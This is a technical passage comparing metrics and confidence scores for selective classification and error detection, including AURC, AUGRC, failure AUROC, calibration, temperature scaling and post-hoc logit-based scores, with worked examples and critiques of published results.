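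### An accurate classifier against one that knows its errors

Galil and colleagues also describe two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but it reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
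| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Excess AURC | 0.05 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 5% | 0 |

The paper gives B's AURC as 0.12, but the area under B's risk-coverage curve is 0.6 + 0.4 · ln(0.4), or about 0.23. A is better by AURC either way. It is also better by log-likelihood, the Brier score and calibration error, which are common measures of predicted probabilities. Yet an investor who acts only on B's confident predictions never makes a bad trade, while one who uses A cannot get the error rate below 5%.

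As with classifiers F and G earlier, the choice of model depends on the reject cost d. A costs the smaller of 0.05 and d per prediction, and B costs 0.6d. B is therefore cheaper when d is below 1/12, which means that a wrong trade costs more than twelve times as much as a missed one. Whatever the value of d, AURC and AUGRC rank A higher and failure AUROC ranks B higher.

### When a method changes the errors it has to detect

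Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for evaluating both error detectors and selective classification. Many detection methods require retraining the classifier, which gives each method different errors to detect. In their example, three methods train a network to distinguish apes from bears and produce identical confidence scores. One method makes the network less accurate but has the highest failure AUROC, because the additional errors are easy to detect.

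A researcher who reports accuracy and failure AUROC separately has to decide how much each matters. AURC combines them in one number. Jaeger and colleagues regard its weighting as natural because AURC averages the error rate among accepted predictions.

Their real example compares ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the classifier and averages its output over many runs. ConfidNet had the better failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its inventors had reported. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets: 0.0670 against 0.0727 on CIFAR-100, and 0.00523 against 0.00532 on CIFAR-10. Traub and colleagues later found that dropout also had the lower AUGRC on both, so this argument for including accuracy in the metric doesn't depend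 on choosing AURC.

The comparison was part of FD-Shifts, a benchmark Jaeger and colleagues built to compare methods from separate research fields. Its six main datasets were house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs, tissue slides and a regrouped version of ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. The tests included ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. The researchers tried twelve confidence scores on convolutional networks and nine on the newer vision transformers.

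None of the specialised methods beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) across the whole range of tests. Either the plain MSP or its average over dropout runs was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and under every kind of change except new classes. On the wildlife photographs, with a convolutional network, the AURC was 0.062 for the plain MSP and 0.053 with dropout, compared with 0.101 for the reserve in Deep Gamblers and 0.143 for ConfidNet. These results date from 2022, so newer scores may do better.

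The benchmark also exposed a rounding problem that can make the MSP look worse than it is. Very confident predictions have probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1, which turns different scores into ties. For the same vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from standard 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raised the failure AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 and lowered the AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095. The difference is larger than many of those between competing methods.

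### 523 classifiers and a required accuracy

Galil and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the fact that classifiers differ in accuracy. When AURC improves, a researcher can't tell whether the confidence score is better or the classifier makes fewer mistakes. They therefore defend failure AUROC as a measure of ranking. For a system with a required accuracy, they recommend reporting the largest coverage at which it reaches that accuracy, which is the quantity maximized in the bounded-improvement model.

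In an evaluation of 523 published ImageNet classifiers that used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, failure AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The best vision transformer could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy. Another network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach either accuracy at any coverage.

In the paper's strongest example against AURC, the same network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had higher accuracy and a better AURC than a small vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM. But the transformer was more than 95% accurate at every coverage below 50%. Someone who needed 96% accuracy and chose by AURC would have picked EfficientNet-V2-XL, which could not reach 96% at any coverage.

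Cattelan and Silva later found that the confidence score was the cause. After a simple adjustment to the score, without retraining, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage, compared with 36.2% for ViT-B/32-SAM with its original score. AURC was therefore better for the classifier with more potential, while coverage at the required accuracy correctly described the system before the adjustment. If a benchmark of published models fixes the score in advance, it can mislead readers about which classifier to build on.

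Ding and colleagues objected to failure AUROC in 2019 because it can rise when a classifier gets worse. If a classifier's least confident correct predictions become wrong but keep their scores, failure AUROC rises because there are no longer correct predictions that are less confident than some errors. In the list for score S, changing the predictions at ranks 3 to 8 from correct to wrong would raise failure AUROC from 0.714 to 1, while accuracy would fall from 70% to 10%.

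Galil and colleagues reply that the altered network is better in one respect, since its user can now separate all correct predictions from all errors. This reply is weak because the altered network can issue only the label at rank 1 without risk, and the original network could issue that label without risk too. At every coverage, the altered network makes at least as many errors as the original. Both metrics reflect this, with AURC rising to 0.707 and AUGRC to 0.405.

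Their empirical reply is stronger. Real training does not normally change labels while leaving every score in place. Across the 523 classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and failure AUROC was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest failure AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. Less accurate classifiers therefore had no general advantage in failure AUROC, although the correlation varied greatly between families of networks. It was 0.84 for one group of 31 vision transformers and −0.68 for 28 XCiT networks. Within a family like XCiT, choosing by failure AUROC alone would tend to favour the less accurate networks.

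A conclusion about a method can also depend on the setting and the metric. Monte Carlo dropout lowered failure AUROC for every network Galil and colleagues tested it on, but it often improved AURC in FD-Shifts. The two studies used different networks and data, and Galil and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged output as the score instead of its maximum. In their study, distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, improved failure AUROC more than any other training technique.

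### Errors at the top of the ranking

Traub and colleagues, who include three of the four people who recommended AURC in the FD-Shifts paper, rejected it two years later. They still want a metric that includes accuracy, but they argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average. Selective risk is a patient's chance of having a wrong label once the system has issued one. Before the system decides whether to issue a label, the patient's chance of receiving an undetected wrong one is the generalised risk.

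"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" sets five requirements for a metric that averages over thresholds. The metric should depend on both accuracy and ranking, improve whenever one of them improves and the other stays the same, have a clear interpretation in terms of ranking, work with any confidence score, and work with any loss. According to the paper, only AUGRC meets all five. AURC doesn't always improve when accuracy or ranking alone improves, and it has no clear interpretation in terms of ranking. Failure AUROC ignores accuracy and applies only when all errors count equally.

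The second requirement is not entirely neutral, because Traub and colleagues measure ranking by failure AUROC. AURC improves whenever an error moves down the list or a wrong label becomes correct. It fails the requirement only when some errors move down and others move up, as with scores S and T, because it gives more weight to changes near the top. The objection therefore depends on whether errors near the top deserve that extra weight.

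Their most persuasive evidence comes from CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers, scored by its reserve, had a more accurate classifier and a better failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout scored by entropy, but a worse AURC. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors on the test set, and four very confident ones caused the first four peaks in its selective risk. Traub and colleagues found that the most confident errors of both methods were on ambiguous or mislabeled images. On a test set of 9,000 images, an error in the most confident prediction adds about 0.0011 to AURC but only about 0.0001 to AUGRC. The increase in AURC is a fifth of the 0.0054 that Jaeger and colleagues had reported for Deep Gamblers.

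The network may have been right about some of those images, so AURC can give a lot of weight to labelling mistakes. If the labels were correct, though, the same four errors would matter very much to a hospital that issues only the most confident 10% of its predictions.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on the six FD-Shifts datasets. They ranked the scores on 500 random resamples of each test set and averaged the ranks. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three confidence scores on five of the six datasets. Statistical tests indicated that the rankings under each metric were stable, so chance variation in the test data is unlikely to explain the changes.

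The size of the effect varies by dataset. In the paper's ranking on the original test sets, the top three are the same under both metrics for the wildlife photographs, the tissue slides and CIFAR-100. On the regrouped ImageNet data, the entropy score of a network trained with Deep Gamblers moves from seventh place to second. The leading scores are often so close that a small change in weighting is enough to reorder them. On the wildlife photographs, for instance, the best three have AUGRCs of 0.0428, 0.0434 and 0.0437.

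All three groups agree that a known requirement should take priority over a general average. Jaeger and colleagues allow evaluation at a single threshold or over a limited range of coverages. Galil and colleagues suggest averaging selective risk only over the coverages that matter, and Traub and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for AUGRC. For example, a hospital whose classifier must label at least 70% of inputs has no reason to consider performance at 10% coverage.

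### What evaluations used in 2025 and 2026

Some papers now use AUGRC, but it has not replaced the older metrics. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses it to choose between models, and *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports it alongside AURC. Rabanser and Papernot mention it as a refinement in measurement, separate from their own analysis of what causes the errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses failure AUROC and AURC. *ShiftGuard* uses the same two metrics and adds selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which lets readers see where two curves cross.

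*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only failure AUROC. Its scores are a language model's stated confidence and the agreement between several sampled answers, and neither has a dependable numerical scale. That is a good reason to avoid calibration measures, but not AURC or AUGRC, which don't need such a scale either.

Some metrics that look different contain the same information. The area under the accuracy–coverage curve is one minus the AURC. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists both, along with the prediction rejection ratio, which rescales AURC so that a random ranking gets 0 and an ideal one gets 1. For a fixed classifier, all three rank scores the same way, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

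Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct defence of AURC's weighting in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, where they use AURC as a training objective. They argue that confident predictions deserve more weight because they remain in the accepted set as the threshold becomes stricter, while uncertain ones soon drop out. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) connects this weighting with inverse focal loss, a training loss that also gives more weight to confident predictions.

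On questions like those used in training, Luo and colleagues' language model had an AURC of 0.44, compared with 0.51 for a version trained for accuracy and calibration. Its most confident 10% of answers were 66.0% accurate, compared with 53.5% for the other version. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a better AURC doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular risk. On medical exam questions, their model met a 75% accuracy requirement while answering only 3.0% of the questions.

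*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) averages the rate of missed cases in critical classes over all coverages. It warns that a method can do well on this average because it is better at 50% to 70% coverage, even though it is worse at the intended 80%. Because AURC is also an average over coverages, *When should we trust the annotation?* reports it together with the coverage achieved at a range of target risks.

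### Details of the calculation

Two papers can report different values of the same metric for the same predictions. For score S, the average of the ten selective risks is 0.224. Joining the ten points with straight lines and dividing the area under them by the width of the coverage range, from 10% to 100%, gives 0.232. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the second method. It also finds that pooling the test predictions of several separately trained models before computing AURC can give a noticeably different result from averaging their AURCs, because the models' confidence values aren't on the same scale.

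For AUGRC, *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* recommends joining the points with straight lines, because averaging the generalised risks adds (1 − acc)/(2n) for n predictions. With score S, averaging gives 0.120 instead of 0.105. The added amount is the same for every score of one classifier, but it can change a comparison between classifiers of different accuracy. It shrinks as the test set grows.

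Tied scores cause larger errors. Jaeger and colleagues found that one published program for AURC put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, which added noise. Another treated the risk as zero below the lowest coverage a score could reach, which favored scores with many ties at the top. If half of all predictions have a confidence of exactly 1 and a tenth of those are wrong, the lowest coverage a threshold can reach is 50%, where the selective risk is 10%, but this program would count the risk as zero at every coverage below that.

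## Confidence scores computed from a trained model's outputs

A hospital that buys a trained network usually can't retrain it, but it can choose the confidence score that decides which labels to withhold. Methods that add or change this score without retraining are called post-hoc, and the simplest use only the network's logits. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its labels and errors no longer change.
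2. Record its logits on images that radiologists have labelled and the network has not trained on.
3. Choose a formula that turns logits into a score. If the formula has an adjustable setting, try several values on some of these images and keep the one with the lowest AURC.
4. Set the threshold on the remaining images, using one of the methods described earlier.

Steps 3 and 4 need separate images because the guarantees for a threshold assume the hospital has already fixed the score. A hospital with few labelled images can instead treat every combination of score and threshold as a candidate and use *Learn then Test* to correct for testing all of them.

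### Six scores from the same logits

The classes are numbered from the highest logit to the lowest, so z₁ and p₁ belong to the predicted class. The last column gives the value of each formula for the X-ray network's logits of 4, 2 and 1.

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | p₁ | 0.844 |
| Softmax margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.730 |
| Maximum logit | z₁ | 4 |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ | 2 |
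| Negative entropy | Σ pₖ ln pₖ | −0.524 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | Σ pₖ² | 0.727 |

With two classes, every score in the table except the maximum logit ranks inputs in the same order, because each rises with the difference between the two logits. With more classes, the scores differ in how they depend on the classes that the network did not choose. The logit margin depends only on the top two classes, while the entropy and the sum of squares also depend on how the remaining probability is spread. Another weakness of the maximum logit is that adding 10 to all the logits of one image raises it by 10, even though the image's softmax probabilities don't change.

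The other scores can beat the MSP only where the softmax outputs are wrong, because the MSP otherwise ranks inputs by e(x).

### DOCTOR's two scores

DOCTOR, the detector by Granese and colleagues, estimates the odds that a prediction is wrong and rejects the prediction if the odds are above a threshold. It has two versions. With g(x) = Σ pₖ², they are

α: (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

β: (1 − MSP) / MSP.

For the X-ray above, the estimated odds are 0.376 with α and 0.185 with β. The β odds fall whenever the MSP rises, so β ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. The α version uses 1 − g(x), which would be the chance of an error if the classifier drew its label at random from the softmax probabilities. Classifiers don't choose labels this way, so α can rank inputs in the wrong order.

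Suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. The sums of squares are 0.50 and 0.386, so α gives a higher confidence to the first image, while β gives a higher confidence to the second. If the class probabilities are true, the probability of error is 0.50 for the first image and 0.48 for the second, so β orders them correctly.

Granese and colleagues justify α with a bound on the error probability:

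1 − √g(x) − Δ(x) ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − g(x) + Δ(x).

Here Δ(x) is 2√(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the softmax probabilities are from the true ones. Even when Δ is zero, the bound places e(x) between 0.29 and 0.50 for the first image and between 0.38 and 0.61 for the second. These ranges overlap, so the bound doesn't show which image has the higher error probability. At a divergence of 0.125, Δ equals 1 and the bound allows any error probability.

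In tests on four image datasets and three text datasets, α's failure AUROC was at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the MSP's on images, and 0.7 to 2.3 points higher on text. The gains on text are doubtful because the same results table gives β and the MSP different AUROCs, although they rank inputs identically. On CIFAR-10, β has 68.5% and the MSP 93.8%, and on reviews of fashion products, β has 89.7% and the MSP 87.4%. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the calculation used too few thresholds. α has the same AUROC as β on all three text datasets, so its apparent lead over the MSP probably comes from the same error. One of these datasets, a set of film reviews, has only two labels, so all three scores must have the same AUROC on it.

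DOCTOR can also use the gradient of the estimated odds to shift each pixel slightly before scoring an image. On CIFAR-10 this raised the failure AUROC of α from 94.0% to 95.2%. The false rejection rate needed to catch 95% of the errors fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. This version requires access to the network's internals. Granese and colleagues had no validation data, so they reported the settings that did well on average across their test datasets. A hospital that has to choose its settings beforehand may gain less.

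### What calibration secures

A score is calibrated if, for every value s, a share s of the predictions with that score are correct. With a calibrated score, the expected selective risk of the accepted predictions is one minus their average score, so the hospital can estimate it without new labels. The hospital can also apply Chow's rule directly by rejecting a label when its score is below 1 − d.

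A calibrated score does not have to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. In the example with 100 X-rays, 13 labels are wrong, so a score of 0.87 for every label is calibrated. But any threshold then accepts either all the labels or none of them, and failure AUROC is 0.5.

The rejector described earlier that doesn't separate group B from group C is a less extreme case. If it gives 0.98 to group A, 0.80 to groups B and C, and 0.40 to group D, its scores are calibrated, but its selective risk at 80% coverage is 8.75% instead of 5%. Conversely, a badly calibrated score can still have the ideal ranking.

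### Is a calibrated MSP the best possible score?

Heng and Soh's first theorem states that the MSP of a calibrated classifier is Neyman–Pearson optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same false rejection rate misses fewer errors. They define calibration separately for each class k, requiring that among the images for which the network gives class k a probability of p, a fraction p belong to class k.

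A network that ignores its input can meet this definition. Suppose that half of all X-rays are normal, 30% show pneumonia and 20% show another disease, and that the network gives every image the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. It is perfectly calibrated and labels every image as normal. Because the MSP is 0.50 for every image, a rule based on it can only reject at random, so at a false rejection rate of 5% it misses 95% of the errors. A rejector that recognises even the most obvious cases of pneumonia does better, so the theorem is false if the competing rules can use the image.

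The mistake is at the start of the proof, which sets the probability of a correct prediction on x equal to the MSP for every x. Calibration guarantees this equality only on average over all images with the same score. The proof would work for a network whose softmax outputs are the true class probabilities for each image, which is a much stronger assumption than calibration.

A weaker theorem holds if the MSP is calibrated, meaning that a fraction s of the predictions with an MSP of s are correct. Given only the MSP, the error probability is then 1 − s, and the earlier proof applies with the MSP in place of x. A calibrated MSP is therefore optimal among rules that use only the MSP. This guarantee is modest, because a constant score is also optimal among rules that use only that score.

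Calibrating each class separately does not always secure even this. The following network has three equally large groups of inputs:

| Network's probabilities | True probabilities | MSP | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The network meets the definition for every class. For example, it gives the first class a probability of 0.40 in two groups, where the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.25, which average 0.40. Yet predictions with an MSP of 0.40 are correct more often than those with an MSP of 0.45. This is possible because the definition averages over inputs where a class is the prediction and inputs where it is only the runner-up. Such averaging can't happen when the MSP is above 1/2, because a class with more than half the probability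 is always the prediction.

The theorem's second part covers the logit margin. With L for the total probability of all classes below the runner-up,

z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + ln(1 + L/p₂).

The first term ranks inputs in the same order as the MSP. The second term is zero when there are two classes and small when L is much smaller than p₂, so in those cases the two scores give the same or nearly the same ranking.

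In practice, the logit margin can be much better than the MSP. Heng and Soh tested a version of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. On ImageNet, its AURC was 0.048 with the logit margin and 0.091 with the MSP. For EVA, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, the AURCs were 0.023 and 0.033. On Amazon product reviews, the MSP was slightly better, with an AURC of 0.122 compared with 0.124 for the logit margin. The logit margin could not have beaten the MSP on ImageNet if the probabilities from CLIP and EVA had been correct for each image.

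### When rescaling changes the order

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every confidence score and to the rejection threshold doesn't change which inputs are rejected. This can greatly improve calibration, but it can't affect AURC, failure AUROC or any other measure that depends only on the ranking of the scores.

The change has to be strictly increasing to preserve the ranking. Histogram binning, a common recalibration method, gives all scores in an interval the same value, so the system can no longer rank those predictions. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, also creates ties. Rabanser and Papernot first list both methods as preserving the order, then advise against binning because of the ties.

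Temperature scaling looks like another order-preserving change, but it isn't one. It divides all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. This leaves the label and the order of the classes within each image unchanged, but it can change the order of the images:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, −10 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 4, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.691 | 0.909 |

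The first image has one strong rival to the predicted class, and the second has two weaker ones. Lowering the temperature reduces the influence of weak rivals faster than that of strong ones. The two images switch order at a temperature of about 0.72 and stay switched at all temperatures below that.

At very low temperatures, the MSP ranks images by the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, because the other logits have almost no effect. At very high temperatures, it ranks them by how far the largest logit is above the average logit. With two classes, the temperature does not affect the ranking.

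The usual way to choose T is to maximise the likelihood of held-out labels, which is good for calibration. Galil and colleagues found that choosing T this way improved the ranking for some ImageNet classifiers and made it worse for others. Cattelan and Silva choose the T with the lowest AURC instead.

### Repairing the score of 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva wanted to know why some very accurate classifiers are so bad at detecting their own errors, and whether a better formula could fix this. Their best score subtracts the mean logit μ from each logit and then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits, the p-norm:

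(z₁ − μ) / (Σ |zₖ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The exponent p is the only setting to tune. A higher p gives more weight to the largest logits. For the X-ray with logits 4, 2 and 1, the score is 0.77 with p = 2 and 0.92 with p = 4. Multiplying all of an image's logits by the same positive number doesn't change its score.

The formula also works when a supplier provides only the softmax probabilities, as long as none has been rounded to zero. The logarithms of these probabilities differ from the logits by the same amount for every class, and subtracting the mean removes this amount.

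Cattelan and Silva used 84 trained classifiers and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated the experiments on ten random splits. Trying the whole numbers from 0 to 10 was enough for p. They measured normalised AURC, which is 0 if all the errors come last in the ranking and 1 if the ranking is random.

They also let every method fall back on the MSP if the new score doesn't beat it. With unlimited tuning data, a method with this fallback can never be worse than the MSP. When they average gains across classifiers, they count any gain of 0.01 or less, including any loss, as zero, which assumes that the fallback always makes the right choice.

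| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average gain, 84 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| DOCTOR's α score | 0.449 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 | 0 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| MSP, T chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| MSP, T chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Maximum logit with p-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

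The first two columns of figures show normalised AURC for the network with the worst MSP ranking in the study by Galil and colleagues, and for an older, less accurate network whose MSP already works well. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the p-norm score reduced normalised AURC by 62% and, as mentioned earlier, let the network reach a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. With the MSP, the error rate at low coverage rose as the network rejected more images.

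On VGG16, no method made a noticeable improvement, and the p-norm score was worse than the MSP. Tuning improved 58 of the 84 classifiers in the sample, and for the other 26 the MSP was already about as good as any alternative. Without tuning, DOCTOR's α score did not beat the MSP by more than 0.01 on any classifier.

Tuning needs few labeled images. With 500, or one for every two classes, the average gain of the p-norm score was 0.067, almost the same as with 5,000. The gain from tuning T fell from 0.058 to 0.052 with the smaller set. A fixed p of 5 gave a gain of 0.068, so the labels are needed mainly to decide whether to fall back on the MSP.

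That check is important for a hospital with three classes. The p-norm ignores signs, so a class with a very low logit can lower the score as much as one with a high logit. If the logits change from (4, 3, −1) to (4, 3, −10), the MSP rises slightly, from 0.727 to 0.731, but the p-norm score with p = 4 falls from 0.64 to 0.54. This matters less with hundreds of classes, most of which have logits close to the mean. The datasets in the study had between 37 and 1,000 classes.

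### Why low-ranked classes matter

Cattelan and Silva's experiments suggested that the p-norm corrects underconfidence, rather than overconfidence as they had expected. Classifiers with very high MSPs tended to rank their predictions well. Those that tuning could improve gave too much probability to implausible classes.

Because ImageNet has a thousand classes, many tiny probabilities can add up. In EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of the network above, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had twice as much influence on the MSP as the runner-up. A tuned temperature reduced their combined influence to 0.5% of the runner-up's, and the p-norm reduced it to 2.4%. The logit margin excludes these classes. All three methods thus reduce the influence of low-ranked classes, which explains why such different formulas improve the same classifiers.

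Cattelan and Silva suspect that the underconfidence comes from training techniques that use soft labels, but they did not test this explanation. Two such techniques are label smoothing, which trains the network to give every wrong class a little probability, and mixup, which trains it on blends of two images with blended labels.

After its confidence score was tuned, a classifier's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy over all inputs, as did the coverage at which it reached a required accuracy. At least for ImageNet classifiers, this is a reason to choose the most accurate network and then tune its confidence score.

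The improvement also held on corrupted images. Cattelan and Silva tuned the score for ResNet-50 on clean images and tested it on corrupted ones. At the second of five levels of corruption, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. Rejecting the least confident predictions could restore 80.8% accuracy on the remaining images, which were 52.3% of the total with the MSP and 58.6% with the p-norm score.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

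Rabanser and Papernot are more pessimistic about rescaling. They compare a classifier with the stricter ideal described earlier, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. At each coverage, the gap is the ideal's accuracy on accepted inputs minus the classifier's. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

They attribute the gap to five sources:

- Bayes noise is the error that even the Bayes classifier would make on the accepted inputs.
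- Approximation error comes from a classifier that falls short of the Bayes classifier.
- Ranking error comes from accepting the wrong inputs.
- Statistical noise comes from a finite test set.
- A remainder covers imperfect training and changes in the population.

Their main theorem states that, apart from the last two sources, the gap is at most the sum of the first three. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose there are two classes, class 1 has a probability of 0.1 on every input, and the classifier always predicts class 1. Its accuracy is 10%, so at 10% coverage the ideal accuracy is 1, the actual accuracy is 0.1 and the gap is 0.9. The Bayes noise is 0.1, and the ranking error is 0 because all inputs are alike. The approximation error, as they define it, is 0, so the bound is 0.1, which is less than the gap.

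The definition is flawed because it compares the probability that the prediction is correct with the probability of class 1. These are equal whenever the classifier predicts class 1, however bad that prediction is. If the classifier correctly predicts the other class with certainty, the approximation error is 1. The proof is also flawed because it replaces part of the gap with the average difference between the probability that a prediction is correct and its actual correctness, and that average is always zero.

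If approximation error were defined as the extra errors that the classifier makes on accepted inputs compared with the Bayes classifier, the bound would hold trivially. Bayes noise and approximation error would add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so the bound would hold even without the ranking error.

A simpler split is exact:

gap = ranking error + (ideal accuracy − accuracy of the ranking by e(x)).

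For the score that confuses groups B and C of the X-rays, the gap at 65% coverage is 10.8 percentage points. Ranking error accounts for 6.9 of these points, which a better score could remove. The other 3.8 remain even when the hospital ranks the images by e(x), and reducing them requires a better classifier or more information about each image.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, and compared the plain MSP, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and ensembles of five networks. Temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the excess AURC about the same. Self-adaptive training reduced the excess AURC slightly, and ensembles reduced it most.

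They credit the improvement to better ranking. But self-adaptive training and ensembles also change which predictions are wrong, and excess AURC depends on accuracy, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the ranking. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their study partly because recent work suggests that ensembles are simply more accurate classifiers. Ensembles also need more computation, since every image must pass through several networks.

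### How much rescaling can achieve

The two papers agree that a strictly increasing change to the score does not improve rejection, and that a temperature chosen for calibration usually improves it only a little. They disagree about whether a hospital can substantially improve the ranking using only the logits.

Two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. Rabanser and Papernot conclude from this that temperature scaling can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, but that doesn't follow. The two inputs in the earlier example tie only at T = 0.72, but their order is reversed at every lower temperature. Changing T from 1 to 0.5 reverses every pair that ties once in between, and there may be many such pairs.

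On EfficientNet-V2-XL, choosing T to improve calibration reduced normalised AURC by 20%, while choosing T to minimise AURC reduced it by 56%. Rabanser and Papernot tested only temperature scaling tuned for calibration, and did not test the p-norm. Their result is therefore evidence against using calibration to improve rejection, but not against rescaling in general.

The type of network probably matters too. The MSP and temperature-scaling results come from networks with standard training, which may leave little underconfidence to correct, as with VGG16. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the p-norm score also did best on a network that Cattelan and Silva trained on CIFAR-100 with an ordinary loss.

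For about a third of the ImageNet classifiers, no formula based on the logits made a noticeable improvement. All these formulas are limited because they give the same score to any two images with identical logits, even if the network's earlier layers represent the images very differently.

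## Learning to predict errors from features and labelled mistakes

Just before a network computes its logits, it represents each image as a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. Images with similar logits can have very different features, and the network may be wrong more often on images with some features than with others. A hospital can run its fixed network on labelled images, record which predictions are wrong, and train a second model to estimate e(x) from the features, or r(x) if some errors are worse than others.

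The second model only has to rank the inputs correctly. Franc and colleagues call s(x) a proper uncertainty score if s(x) < s(x′) whenever r(x) < r(x′). A higher uncertainty score means lower confidence, so the hospital accepts the inputs with the lowest scores first. Any strictly increasing function of r(x) is proper. So is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), if the softmax outputs are the true probabilities and all errors have the same loss.

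### Regressing the classifier's loss

The simplest method uses the classifier's loss on each example as the target. It takes x as input and chooses the function s that minimises

(1/n) Σ (loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) − s(xᵢ))².

When every error has a loss of 1, the target is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. In group C of the X-rays, the classifier mislabels 6 of the 15 images. If the error-predicting model can identify the group but can't tell its images apart, it must give them all the same score, and the squared error is lowest when that score is 0.40, the group's average loss. Over all possible functions s, the expected squared error is lowest when s(x) = r(x), the expected loss given x.

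The method is therefore Fisher consistent, which means that minimizing its loss exactly, over the whole data distribution and all possible functions, would give a proper score. The hospital can't infer from this how good the score will be with 1,000 examples, or with a model too simple to represent r(x).

### The SELE loss

Squared error rewards accurate values, although a rejector needs only the order. Franc and colleagues therefore also propose SELE, short for "selective classifier learning", a loss that depends on the order alone. With ℓᵢ for the classifier's loss on example i, it is

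(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓᵢ · [s(xᵢ) ≤ s(xⱼ)],

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. An error adds more to the total if it ranks above many other predictions. For score S in the earlier list of ten predictions, the errors at ranks 2, 9 and 10 add 9, 2 and 1, so SELE is 12/100, or 0.12.

SELE is meant as a stand-in for AURC that is easier to minimise. Franc and colleagues state that, without ties, AURC is between SELE and twice SELE. The upper limit is wrong, because if only the most confident of four predictions is an error, AURC is 0.521 and SELE is 0.25. The upper limit holds whenever selective risk never falls as coverage rises.

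With equal error costs and no ties, SELE is the average of the generalised risks, so it equals AUGRC calculated by averaging. For a fixed classifier, it therefore ranks scores the same way failure AUROC does and can disagree with AURC, as it does on scores S and T.

Gradient methods can't minimise SELE directly because the bracket jumps between 0 and 1. The practical version replaces it with

ln(1 + exp(s(xⱼ) − s(xᵢ))).

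For any two inputs x and z, the expected loss is then lowest when s(x) − s(z) = ln r(x) − ln r(z). The ideal score is therefore ln r(x) plus any constant. This score is proper, so this version is also Fisher consistent. Group C's ideal score is ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than group B's.

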